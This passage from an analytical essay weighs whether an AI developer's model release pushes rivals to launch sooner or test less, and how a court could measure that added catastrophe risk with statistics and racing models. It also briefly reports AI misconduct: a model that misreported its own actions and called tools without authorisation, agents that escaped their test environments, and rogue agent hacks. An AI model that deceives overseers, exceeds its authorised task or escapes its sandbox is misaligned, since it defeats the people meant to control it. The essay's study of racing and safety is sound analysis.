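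The best-documented episode of 2026 is evidence that pressure does not always lead firms to cut corners. On 3 September OpenAI began a phased release of GPT-6 Astra, which it said surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). On 28 September it cancelled the successor due in October, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to Stanciuc (2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). The model did not always report its actions accurately, and it sometimes went beyond the task a user had authorised, trying to call outside tools without permission, according to an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (吕, 2026, *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级*). Also on 28 September, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 at an unchanged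 price, advertising speeds at least 30 percent higher than its predecessor's.

OpenAI gave up a launch while its closest competitor was releasing a new product. A defendant in A's position would cite this to show that a rival under pressure can still stop. But it is only one case, and OpenAI had unusual reasons for caution. Its agents had repeatedly escaped their test environments, and Florida filed its request for court-ordered guardrails the same day. Competitive pressure may also be why the launch was set for October, only about a month after the previous model.

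All five episodes are famous, so they are a poor guide to how often rivals react. Reporters are much more likely to cover a company that declares a code red than one that reads a competitor's announcement and carries on with its plans.

### What the releasing firm knows

Some of the most useful evidence may come from A itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) defends Anthropic's strategy of a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company pulls the others towards safer practices by example, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A plaintiff suing Anthropic could introduce that sentence despite the hearsay rule, because a party's own statements are admissible against it. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) treats it as an admission that Anthropic's racing induces others to race. According to *Anthropic hits pause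 on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), several safety researchers who have broken with the company make a similar charge, that it has pushed the industry closer to AI that improves itself.

A jury might find the admission striking, but it is about leadership in general and does not identify a release, a rival or a number of months. Amodei also says that Anthropic influences other companies toward responsible practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. A firm that wants credit for this has to prove it as a plaintiff has to prove haste, with evidence of what particular rivals did before and after.

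A may also speed up its rivals by helping them. A developer can send large numbers of questions to a competitor's model and train its own on the answers, a technique called distillation. 吕 reports that Anthropic added filters against distillation to Sonnet 5.5. B could not have copied A's model this way if A had kept it private. The plaintiff does not have to prove anyone's state of mind here, and A's server logs may show who sent the questions and how many they sent.

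### Estimating the effect from release dates

If no memo survives, an expert may try to infer the effect from a pattern of launches. All three available methods compare what rivals did with an estimate of what they would have done without the release.

Economists developed the event study to measure how news affects share prices. They use a company's usual relationship with the market to predict its return on the day of the news, then subtract that prediction from the actual return. An expert in A's case would replace share prices with B's conduct, such as the number of days B spends testing each model. The expert would estimate the normal figure from a period before A's launch and measure how far B departed from it in the following months. The method works best when the event was a surprise. OpenAI launched GPT-4o before the Google event that allegedly prompted it, so a study covering only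 the weeks after that event, on 14 May, would have missed the whole effect.

Comparing B with a developer unaffected by A helps account for changes that would have happened anyway. Suppose B's average gap between releases falls from 6 months to 5 after A enters the market, while the gap at a developer that does not compete with A falls from 6 months to 5.4. The second fall suggests that 0.6 months of B's change had nothing to do with A, which leaves 0.4 months as the estimate of A's effect. A suitable comparison developer is hard to find. Every frontier firm watches A, and if the comparison developer also reacted to A, subtracting its change hides part of the effect. A company that makes weather-forecasting models may ignore A, but its release schedule is a poor guide to B's.

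The third method models the time to the next release. It estimates the monthly rate at which B launches a new model, given that it has not yet done so, and tests whether that rate rises after a competitor's launch:

r(t) = r₀(t) × exp(β × L(t) + γ × X(t))

Here r₀(t) is B's normal launch rate t months after its last release. L(t) equals 1 during, say, the three months after a competitor's launch and 0 otherwise. X(t) is other influences, such as B's computing power, and γ measures their effect. If β is 0.18, exp(β) is about 1.2, and B is about 20 percent more likely to launch in any given month of that period. The method can use models that B has not yet released, which a simple average of completed gaps leaves out.

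All three methods suffer from the small number of frontier releases. Take an invented example. Rivals' gaps between releases average 6 months normally and 5 months when a competitor has just launched. In both groups the gaps typically vary by about 2 months around the average (a standard deviation of 2), and the expert has six gaps in each group. The standard error of the difference is

√(2²/6 + 2²/6) ≈ 1.15 months.

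With so few observations, a 95 percent confidence interval extends about 2.2 standard errors either way. After a competitor's release, rivals launch an estimated 1 month sooner, give or take about 2.6 months. The data are therefore compatible with anything from launching 3.6 months sooner to launching 1.6 months later.

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of one month at the usual 5 percent significance level, the expert would need roughly

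2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2² / 1² ≈ 63 gaps in each group.

Those 126 gaps would take about 58 company-years to accumulate. Five developers would need almost twelve years, and the industry would be very different by then. Even this estimate is optimistic, because the gaps are not all independent. When one launch hurries four rivals at once, their four shortened gaps are closer to one observation than to four.

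A's lawyers would correctly say that the example shows no statistically significant effect, but a study this small would usually miss a true shift of less than about two and a half months, so the result gives no good reason to think the effect is zero. A civil plaintiff only has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. If an expert started with no view either way and trusted the data completely, the same figures would imply roughly a four-in-five chance that rivals do launch sooner. But a judge who screens expert evidence for reliability might well exclude such an imprecise estimate, and even if the judge admitted it, the jury would have almost no basis for deciding the amount.

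Developers' internal schedules would help more than additional years of release data. If a court ordered developers to produce them, the expert could measure how far each launch moved from its planned date. This would remove much of the variation, because the plans already allow for some models taking longer to build. If the remaining spread is half a month instead of two months, six launches in each group are enough to detect a one-month shift. A plaintiff should therefore try to obtain the schedules before paying for elaborate statistics on public release dates.

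An average effect can also mislead about a single case. In lawsuits over drugs and chemicals, some American courts have asked whether exposure more than doubled the risk of the disease, reasoning that otherwise the plaintiff's own illness probably had another cause. The Ninth Circuit took this approach when the *Daubert* litigation returned to it in 1995. Under this test, a plaintiff in the launch-rate example would lose, because a 20 percent increase would mean that only one in six launches in the following months was extra. Sander Greenland and James Robins explained in 1988 that this reasoning can fail because an exposure may bring forward every case of a disease while raising the rate only modestly. Similarly, A's release might bring forward all of B's launches by a few weeks. That is enough for factual cause in the case of any launch whose earlier date also made the harm more likely.

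### Why launches bunch together anyway

Frontier developers buy chips from the same few suppliers and raise money in the same markets. When a new generation of chips arrives, several firms start and finish large training runs at about the same time. Their models then appear within weeks of each other, even if no firm is reacting to another. A firm also cannot build a frontier model in the three weeks after a rival's announcement. It can only release something that was nearly ready, so much of what looks like a response will already have been scheduled, as o3-mini was.

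When several firms release models around the same time, it is hard to tell which release a rival was responding to. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #77* covers new models from OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Meta in a single issue, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reaching the public on 9 July 2026. If a fourth company had then moved its launch forward, any of the three might have been the reason. If firm A's release and firm C's were each enough to make the rival move, neither passes the ordinary test of factual cause, because the rival would have moved without it, and so neither firm would be responsible. Courts avoid this result in the textbook case of two fires that merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. They treat each person who set a fire as a cause. This exception would help a plaintiff against A only if A's release alone would have been enough to move the rival.

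Governments also affect release dates. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and let officials approve access customer by customer. An expert who assumed that OpenAI freely chose the 9 July date would be measuring the government's security concerns along with OpenAI's reaction to its competitors.

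Labs that face similar problems can each slow down without one following the other. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as the second leading lab, after OpenAI, to reveal that it had temporarily paused some advanced training. Anthropic paused after two incidents involving its own systems, but someone who saw only the two pauses might conclude that it had followed OpenAI.

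Public release dates can also be the wrong events to study. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it was using a system called "Model 2" heavily for its own coding and research and had no plans to release it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes an analyst who thought Anthropic might reach artificial general intelligence first if the others slowed down and it did not pause internally. A rival who shared that view would speed up even without a public release.

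The most serious confounder is AI's own contribution to research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers attributed much of the speed-up to help from AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

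A trend like that can create the whole effect in the invented example. Suppose no rival ever reacts to a competitor's launch. Gaps average 7 months in the early years and 4 months later, because AI has made research faster. Releases also become more frequent, so more of the later gaps happen to follow a competitor's launch. If the group without a recent launch contains four early gaps and two late ones, its average is (4 × 7 + 2 × 4) / 6, or 6 months. If the other group contains two early gaps and four late ones, its average is 5. The expert finds that gaps are a month shorter after a competitor's launch, but only because more of those gaps come from the later years. Comparing only gaps from the same period would remove the error but leave even fewer gaps to compare.

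METR's work also depended heavily on access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could accelerate other developers. An expert for the plaintiff would want the same evidence, and could point out that Anthropic apparently believes rivals speed up when they learn how the company works.

### Measurements from other races

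Economists have measured racing more successfully in fields with better records. In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (1997), Josh Lerner studied makers of computer disk drives from 1971 to 1988, when success depended largely on how densely a drive could store data. He compared firms by how far they trailed the leader and found that those behind it were the most likely to improve on their own best density.

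This supports the claim that being overtaken makes a firm work harder, which is what a plaintiff would say happened to B. But Lerner measured innovation in disk drives, which don't become more dangerous as they become denser, and didn't test whether the followers took less care.

In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein measured how carefully scientists worked. Structural biologists work out the shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database, the Protein Data Bank. It includes the dates when a team collected its experimental data and deposited the finished structure, along with standard measures of the structure's quality. Hill and Stein used what scientists knew about each protein beforehand to predict how much attention its structure would attract. The most promising proteins drew more competing teams, which finished the structures faster but at lower quality.

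Important proteins might simply be harder to work on, so Hill and Stein looked at researchers in large publicly funded consortia, who faced the same scientific difficulties but had less to gain from publishing first. Among those researchers, the link between a protein's promise and a rushed, poorer structure was much weaker, which makes it much more likely that competition caused the haste.

*Scooped!*, a companion study by the same economists, estimated the penalty for losing such a race. Teams that came second were 2.5 percent less likely to publish, 18 percent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, and received 20 percent fewer citations. The loser still got about 45 percent of the two papers' combined citations. Surveyed scientists expected a larger penalty than the study found. If AI executives make the same mistake, a release could frighten a rival into dropping tests even when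 it threatens few of the rival's sales.

The protein studies are the best evidence from outside a laboratory that racing lowers quality, and experiments in which players choose between safe and unsafe moves bear on the size of the danger. But the protein studies measure competition that every team faced all the time, while a lawsuit concerns a single release. They may be more useful as a model for record-keeping. If a regulator required developers to record when they finished training each model, when they launched it and which tests they ran in between, future experts would have roughly the data on AI that Hill and Stein had on proteins.

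### What Anthropic's pause could reveal

Every claim about induced risk depends on what B would have done if A had waited. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it was waiting, and its rivals' behaviour over the following months may provide some evidence.

Amodei's essay describes three separate delays, which press reports have sometimes confused. Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. It had limited one frontier model to internal use while it strengthened monitoring. It had also postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the passage on general releases but applies the six weeks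 to the model's release. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces the original paragraph, where the six weeks clearly refer to pretraining. An expert who confused the two would look for a reaction from rivals in the wrong months. The pause on releases is the one relevant to A's case, and Amodei makes its end depend on the quality of the classifiers and gives no date.

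Rivals might now take more time and run more tests, if Anthropic's launches had been hurrying them, or they might speed up because they see a chance to get ahead. Anthropic warned in June, in a statement reported by Quartz (2026), that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". An expert has to say in advance which result would count for which side. A slowdown would support a plaintiff's argument that A should have waited, while if rivals sped up, A could argue that waiting would have made matters worse.

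The circumstances make either result hard to interpret. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI had already paused training in September, and that Altman and Brockman published their own proposal for limits on AI on the same day as Amodei's essay. In August, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, had compared the industry to racing cars slowing together under a yellow flag, without any formal agreement. If OpenAI now launches later than expected, its own safety problems may be the reason. Johnson also suggests that Anthropic meant the pause to nudge other companies towards a larger halt, so a rival might have slowed down because Amodei's argument persuaded it, even if it felt no less pressure from Anthropic's products.

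Outsiders cannot be sure how much Anthropic has slowed down, either. According to a footnote in the essay quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the delay, but far from all of it. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had merely reached a natural gap between training runs. Rivals who suspect this have no reason to change their plans.

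Share prices are an equally poor guide. ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, but Nolan reports that rumours had spread over the preceding weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption. The shares had also been trading for less than two weeks, too short a time to establish how they normally move. A simple event study would therefore be unreliable. It would attribute the rise to investors welcoming the delay, perhaps because they expected rivals to slow down as well.

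Even a large response would be hard to detect from release dates alone. Six weeks is less than the two-month spread in the invented example, and four or five rivals reacting to one pause are close to a single observation. December launches would be weak evidence because companies will have settled most of those plans before Anthropic's announcement.

The internal schedules would be far more useful, especially the versions each rival had on 29 November. A regulator with the power to demand them could compare the planned dates and tests with what each company had done by the spring. It should ask soon and be careful with the reasons the companies give. Subscribers are already suing several of them for allegedly agreeing to slow down, so a company that did delay a model because Anthropic had paused would have a strong incentive to record a different reason.

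## From faster or less careful rivals to added risk of catastrophe

Suppose a court obtains B's schedules, and they prove that A's release moved B's launch from August to June. The court now knows about two months and some cancelled tests. To calculate N, the expected uninsurable harm in Weil's formula, it needs a probability of catastrophe, so an expert has to convert the change in B's conduct into risk. The conversion follows from the definitions of own risk and induced risk:

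total added risk = own risk + Σ (change in a rival's speed or care × risk per unit of that change)

The sum includes every rival that responded to the release, with two terms for a rival that both hurried and dropped tests. Own risk is a probability, such as the 0.2 percent in Weil's drug-trial example. An expert would measure a change in speed in months, and a change in care in whatever the rival cut, such as weeks of testing. The risk per unit is then in percentage points per month, or per week of testing lost, and multiplying it by the change gives a result in percentage points. Every term compares what happened with what would have happened if A had behaved properly. For the under-tested release, proper behavior would have been a launch in May rather than no launch.

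The figures in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that B's model has a dangerous tendency to deceive, a 60 percent chance that the dropped tests would have caught it, and a 2 percent chance that such a fault leads to catastrophe if undetected. Dropping the tests then adds 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.02, or 0.06 percentage points, to the risk of catastrophe. Suppose also that each month a frontier developer gains by speeding up adds 0.01 percentage points. B gains two months and C and D gain one each, which adds 0.04 points. The induced risk is 0.1 percent, the same amount that raised N from $2 billion to $3 billion in the drug-trial example.

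The number of months in this calculation may differ from the change in B's launch schedule. A June launch puts a finished model on sale two months sooner, but B won't necessarily reach the next level of capability two months sooner. The launch date matters for corner-cutting because it determines which tests B had time to run, but the risk from early arrival depends on how much time B's research gained, which could be much less than two months or none at all.

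Analysts can also easily count the same danger twice. If an expert estimates the risk per month from past cases in which firms both hurried and cut their testing, the estimate already includes the risk from the missing tests, and adding a separate term for it would inflate the total.

Nobody has measured the risk per unit for frontier AI. Experts would have to rely on theory, which at least shows what assumptions the answer depends on.

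### Why a competitor's progress can make a developer less careful

The usual starting point is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a given capability and chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner's level of precautions is s, the AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity between teams, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

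If the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable one wins, and it takes precautions equal to its lead divided by e, up to the maximum of 1. If it took more, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking it. Suppose B leads A by 0.6 and e is 1. B's precautions are 0.6, and the risk of disaster is 40 percent. If A then improves enough to halve B's lead, B cuts its precautions to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70 percent. A still loses the race and never builds the AI, so its own risk is zero and the extra 30 percentage points are all induced risk.

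A release also reveals what a firm can do, which can be dangerous even if nobody has become more capable. Suppose two teams have enmity (e) of 1, and capability varies over a range twice as wide as the range of precautions. By the model's formulas, the risk of disaster is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability and about 42 percent if both capabilities are public. The risk is higher because the leader knows when a competitor is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues found that the effect can reverse when enmity is low and capability matters little.

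Later work gives A a better defense on this point. *Information Hazards in AI Races* describes how a developer that overestimates a rival may invest too much in capability and too little in safety. If B had overestimated A, a disappointing launch by A could therefore lead B to shift investment back toward safety. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, since a firm that can hide its progress can build a larger lead before anyone responds. Whether publishing a model's capabilities adds risk therefore depends on what rivals would otherwise have believed.

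### Gan's three racing labs

Armstrong and colleagues model corner-cutting, while Gan's hazard model, introduced at the start, deals with speed. It covers three labs during a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and serving customers, and keeps the same shares throughout. Safety stays at 5 percent. At the assumed racing speed, capability research takes 50 percent, the takeoff lasts 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. Gan took the takeoff length and the probability from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

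The monthly hazards add up over the takeoff to a cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A probability of 75 percent corresponds to an H of about 1.39. The industry's H is the average of the three labs' values, so each lab contributes a third of its own H.

A lab that goes faster reaches the end of the takeoff sooner, so it collects its profits earlier and has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, such as market leadership. In the baseline, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. A lab that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level.

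The lab has to weigh these gains against the extra danger. A catastrophe from A's research would destroy the commercial value of all three labs, but A considers only the loss of its own, which is a third of the total. With N labs, each counts only 1/N of the danger it adds. A's gain in the odds of winning comes entirely at the expense of B and C. Harm to the public does not enter the labs' calculations, so the model probably understates how much of the danger a real firm would ignore.

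Gan expresses the result as the cut in cumulative hazard a lab requires before it accepts one more month of delay. Under a common rule that bound all three labs and maximised their joint profits, they would accept the month for a cut of at least 0.0025. A racing lab requires at least 0.083, about 33 times as much. Of that 0.083, 0.0025 comes from the ordinary preference for earlier profits, 0.005 from ignoring the other labs' losses, and 0.075 from the contest. The common rule would cut research to 0.06 percent of computing power, lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and reduce the probability of catastrophe to 6 percent.

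The contest's large share results partly from how Gan set up the model. Gan set the contest's strength so that racing labs would choose 50 percent research, but nobody has observed real labs choosing that level because of a race. Other models differ on how much danger restrains competitors. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the risk of catastrophe appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the decision about when to deploy, so a larger catastrophe deters nobody. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a high enough risk makes permanent racing unprofitable even for selfish firms.

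### Splitting the added risk

Gan also calculated what happens when one lab, A, holds back alone. If A cuts its research from 50 percent to 0.06 percent, B and C respond by slowing from 50 percent to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 57 percent. A's decision to race therefore adds 18 percentage points. Gan does not divide this increase between the risk from A's own research and the risk from B and C speeding up in response, but his formula makes it possible to do so.

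At 0.06 percent research, a lab's H is about 0.06. If A slowed down and B and C stayed at 50 percent, industry hazard would be

(0.06 + 1.39 + 1.39) / 3 ≈ 0.94,

which corresponds to a probability of about 61 percent. A's own research therefore accounts for about 14 of the 18 points, and the response of B and C accounts for the other 4.

The same calculation works for Gan's two milder cases of restraint:

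| A's research share | Rivals' share after responding | Risk if rivals stayed at 50% | Risk after they respond | Own risk (points) | Induced risk (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 61% | 57% | 14 | 4 |
| 5% | 44% | 66.5% | 65% | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 46% | 69% | 68% | 6 | 1 |

Gan's published figures are rounded, so the entries in the last column could be off by half a point.

The split changes if the rivals' response is counted first. Gan's 57 percent implies that a lab at 35 percent research has an H of about 1.24. If B and C slowed to that level while A kept racing, industry hazard would be about 1.29 and the probability of catastrophe about 72 percent. The rivals' slowdown then accounts for about 3 percentage points of the reduction, and A's for about 15. The order matters because a given cut in hazard lowers the probability of catastrophe by fewer points when the remaining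 hazard is high. In most cases where the cut removes one cause of catastrophe, another cause would still produce one.

An expert can avoid the problem by dividing the cumulative hazard instead of the probability. In either order, A's own research adds about 0.44 and the rivals' response adds about 0.10, so a little under a fifth of the added hazard is induced. Order also hardly matters when the risks are small, such as an own risk of 0.2 percent and an induced risk of 0.1 percent. A court would need the split if it excluded induced risk or had to share the total among several firms, but not if it charged A for both kinds of risk, because the total is 18 points in either order.

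Gan's figures also give both factors in the formula. By his equation for arrival dates, a lab at 35 percent research takes about 20 months to finish the takeoff instead of 18. A's decision to race therefore makes each of its two rivals finish about two months earlier, or about four months in total. Dividing the induced hazard of 0.10 by that total gives a risk per unit of about 0.024 for each month that one rival gains.

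This illustration uses assumed numbers, and the conduct it models does not fit most lawsuits. Labs in Gan's model choose one speed for the whole takeoff, and the model has no launch dates, so a plaintiff could not attribute the 4 points to a single release. The comparison is also with a lab that has almost stopped capability research, a much stricter standard than any duty of care a court is likely to impose. The 10 percent row is closer to a plausible standard, though still drastic, and its induced risk is only about 1 point.

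The risk added per month also depends heavily on the assumed overall danger. At 75 percent, one rival finishing the takeoff two months sooner adds about 1.3 percentage points. At 25 percent, Gan's lower case, it adds about 0.8. Gan also cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, and at 5 percent the same two months add about 0.2 points. That figure is rough, because below about 12 percent, racing at the assumed speed no longer follows from the model. Still, 0.2 percent of $1 trillion is $2 billion, so the issue would be large enough to argue about even under a low estimate of the danger.

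Averaging the labs' hazards is a further assumption, and it favours the plaintiff's case on own risk. Fudenberg and Koh assume instead that danger depends only on how far the most capable firm is ahead of the current state of safety. If A and B are level and racing, and A stops, the danger is unchanged as long as B carries on at the same speed. A's racing therefore adds risk only if B would have slowed down too, so all of the added risk is induced. The same assumption also favours A when it is clearly in the lead. If its release helps B catch up without overtaking, B's extra speed adds no danger, because A is still the most capable firm.

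Each assumption fits a different kind of catastrophe. Gan's fits accidents like the one at the water plant, where B's own model escaped, because each additional careless developer adds another chance of an accident. Fudenberg and Koh's fits a danger posed by the world's most advanced system, whoever owns it. An expert who estimates A's induced risk should say which kind of catastrophe the estimate covers.

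### When a rival's response lowers the risk

So far, B and C have slowed down when A did, which means that A's racing had sped them up. But they could also speed up when A slows down. In Gan's model, A's restraint improves B's chance of winning the prize. An extra month of speed may now raise B's odds of winning by more, but B also has more to lose in a catastrophe. When the prize is large, the second effect is stronger and B slows down.

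If N labs start at equal speeds and A slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down exactly when the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value each lab keeps without winning. This threshold is 0 with two labs, so the rival always slows down. It rises to 3 with three labs and 8 with four. If the prize is below the threshold and the labs are not already going as fast as they can, A's restraint makes the others speed up. In that case, A's racing would have held them back, and its induced risk would be negative.

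Gan's baseline has three labs and a prize of exactly 3, which puts it at the threshold. B and C respond only to a large change in A's speed, so it would be a mistake to scale down the 4 points from the extreme case in proportion to a smaller change by A.

B would react differently in other models. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. According to UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three economists work, if one firm can credibly commit to going slower and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too. That supports the plaintiff, but the model also weakens the claim that a rival's extra spending is always dangerous. If B responds to A's release by buying more computing power, B always reaches advanced AI sooner, but the risk rises only when the number of firms is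 above a certain threshold. With only a few competitors, B may put enough of the new resources into safety to reduce the risk.

Fudenberg and Koh's answer is harder for a court to use. If the danger is low, both firms race whatever happens, and if it is high, restraint is sustainable but permanent racing is not. In between, the same two firms facing the same incentives can settle into either of two patterns. In one, B races regardless of what A does, so A's induced risk would be zero. In the other, each firm holds back as long as the other does, and a single departure can set off a permanent race, so A's induced risk would be very large. A court can't work out which pattern it is looking at from economic data about costs, prizes and hazards, so it would have to find out from B's files what B was planning.

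How A releases its model also matters. Gan shows that if every lab immediately published all its capability findings, the race would slow to the pace of the common rule, because no lab could get ahead. Weil's hypothetical, in which Meta publishes a model and OpenAI hurries in response, is far from meeting that condition. Other labs keep their findings private, so they still have a lead to compete for. A firm that publishes its weights therefore can't rely on Gan's result unless its competitors do the same.

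A may also make its rivals more careful, for instance by publishing a better method of testing for deception. That reduces the risk of each month of their research but, judging by the model, they would use part of the improvement to go faster. When Gan made safety research more productive, the faster race cancelled between 26 and 34 percent of the reduction in risk. When he raised every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the labs increased capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the probability of catastrophe fell from 75 to about 54 percent. A should get credit for the reduction in risk that remains after its rivals speed up. An expert who credits A with the full benefit of the safer method will produce too favourable an estimate.

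### Whether an earlier release gives society time to adapt

A's most important factual argument is that releasing early makes everyone safer. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand AI systems, adjust the economy and write regulation. A version of the essay posted as *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond* adds that if powerful AI arrives while there is less spare computing power, progress afterwards may be slower and easier to manage. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that developers learn how to make the next system safe by studying the current one in use. OpenAI still explains its release policy this way, and Ziad Reslan of its product policy staff set out the reasons in January on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Reslan, 2026).

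It is hard to dispute that if A has already built a model and is using it internally, keeping it secret leaves everyone else unprepared for it. But the argument assumes that releasing the model earlier brings the next, more dangerous system forward by less time than the release itself was moved up. Suppose A could launch in March or May, and the next large advance would otherwise come in December. Launching in March gives society nine months to adapt instead of seven. If the March launch leads rivals to reach that advance in September, society gets only six months, one less than if A had waited until May.

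Safety researchers can also make progress before the release, since some of their work does not require A's model to be public. In Gan's model, they learn at a steady monthly rate whether or not anyone launches anything. In the racing case, one more month of delay removes about 0.108 of cumulative hazard through extra safety knowledge and adds back about 0.026 through longer exposure to existing systems. The reduction is much larger than the increase, but only at the assumed rate of learning. If the full-speed takeoff took 9 months, exposure would add 0.064 and the advantage of delay would be much smaller.

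OpenAI could object that this leaves out the whole benefit of deployment, because Gan assumes researchers learn nothing extra from a model in public use. His results allow a rough test of this objection. If safety research became 25 percent more productive throughout the takeoff, racing risk would fall from 75 to 66 percent, even after the labs sped up in response. That 9-point reduction is larger than the 4 points of risk induced by A's racing. So the adaptation argument could succeed if releases taught researchers that much. A would have to show that they do, by pointing to faults found only after launch and fixes that other developers then adopted. A suitable standard is the OpenAI essay's own call for safety progress to increase relative to capability progress.

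Cybersecurity offers a more specific test. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a lab's decision about when to give a new AI system to defenders, who repair software, and to attackers, who exploit it. Defenders must find a flaw, write a repair, test it, ship it and wait for people to install it, while an attacker needs only a working exploit. If the lab gives the system to both sides at once, defenders gain no head start and may end up worse off than before. If defenders get it first, they can make repairs while attackers are still using the previous generation. Landolt and colleagues mention that Mozilla used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before the system's public release.

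On this evidence, society adapts because the right people get access early, and an early public launch is a poor way to arrange that. A firm that gave hospitals, utilities and software companies several weeks of early access to its model could make the adaptation argument in good faith. The argument would be much weaker coming from firm A in the provocative release case, which chose its date to spoil B's conference. However, the study's capability estimates come from a panel of language models, and it includes only one lab, so it cannot show whether early access for defenders would alarm competitors as much as a public launch. It also concerns attackers misusing AI, while the catastrophes in Gan's model come from AI systems that escape control.

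### How people behave in a simulated race

The models assume that developers calculate their best response. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They paired participants recruited online, each acting for a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a larger immediate payoff. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, but a winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. For someone who always played Unsafe, the chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

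The researchers had registered their two main predictions in advance, and both failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent chose Unsafe as often as those facing 60 percent, about 56 percent of the time. Players' general attitude to risk, measured by a choice of gambles, did not predict what they did in the race. In a group the researchers added later, with a maximum risk of 10 percent, players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. A higher risk to themselves therefore made players a little less reckless, up to a point. This is weak evidence that liability on B alone may not stop B from rushing.

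The results on induced risk come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers devised after seeing the first results. Their main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. In the simpler version of the analysis, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high after an opponent had played Unsafe as after the opponent had played Safe. This fits the idea that carelessness spreads between competitors.

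The finding is less secure than it looks because some pairs may have been more reckless than others from the start. Each player's choices would then match the other's even if neither influenced the other. In a second analysis that allowed for such differences between pairs, the increase in the odds for players who were level and had just played Safe was about a third, compared with 80 to 90 percent in the main regressions. The smaller increase narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057).

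The effect in the study's title is weaker again, so a defence lawyer could easily challenge an expert who relied on the title. Players who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, but this result was only just significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect was reversed, with those who were ahead taking more risks.

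The under-tested version of A's launch resembles an opponent's Unsafe move, which was the better predictor. The careful version leaves B behind without setting a bad example, so any added risk would have to come from the effect of falling behind, for which the evidence is thin. Even for the under-tested version the match is imperfect, because an Unsafe move in the game was also a fast one, so nobody can tell whether players were copying their opponent's carelessness or trying to keep up.

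Firms also differ greatly from the participants, who spent about 20 minutes on the task for a small fee and a bonus of at most £5. A frontier developer has safety staff, lawyers and a board, any of whom might stop a reckless launch, though it also has far more money at stake. Every pair in the experiment was competing, so there was no comparison group without a rival. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so the study did not include a shared catastrophe. It can help to show that a rival might become less careful, but it does not measure the second factor in the formula, the amount of risk that each unit of lost care adds.

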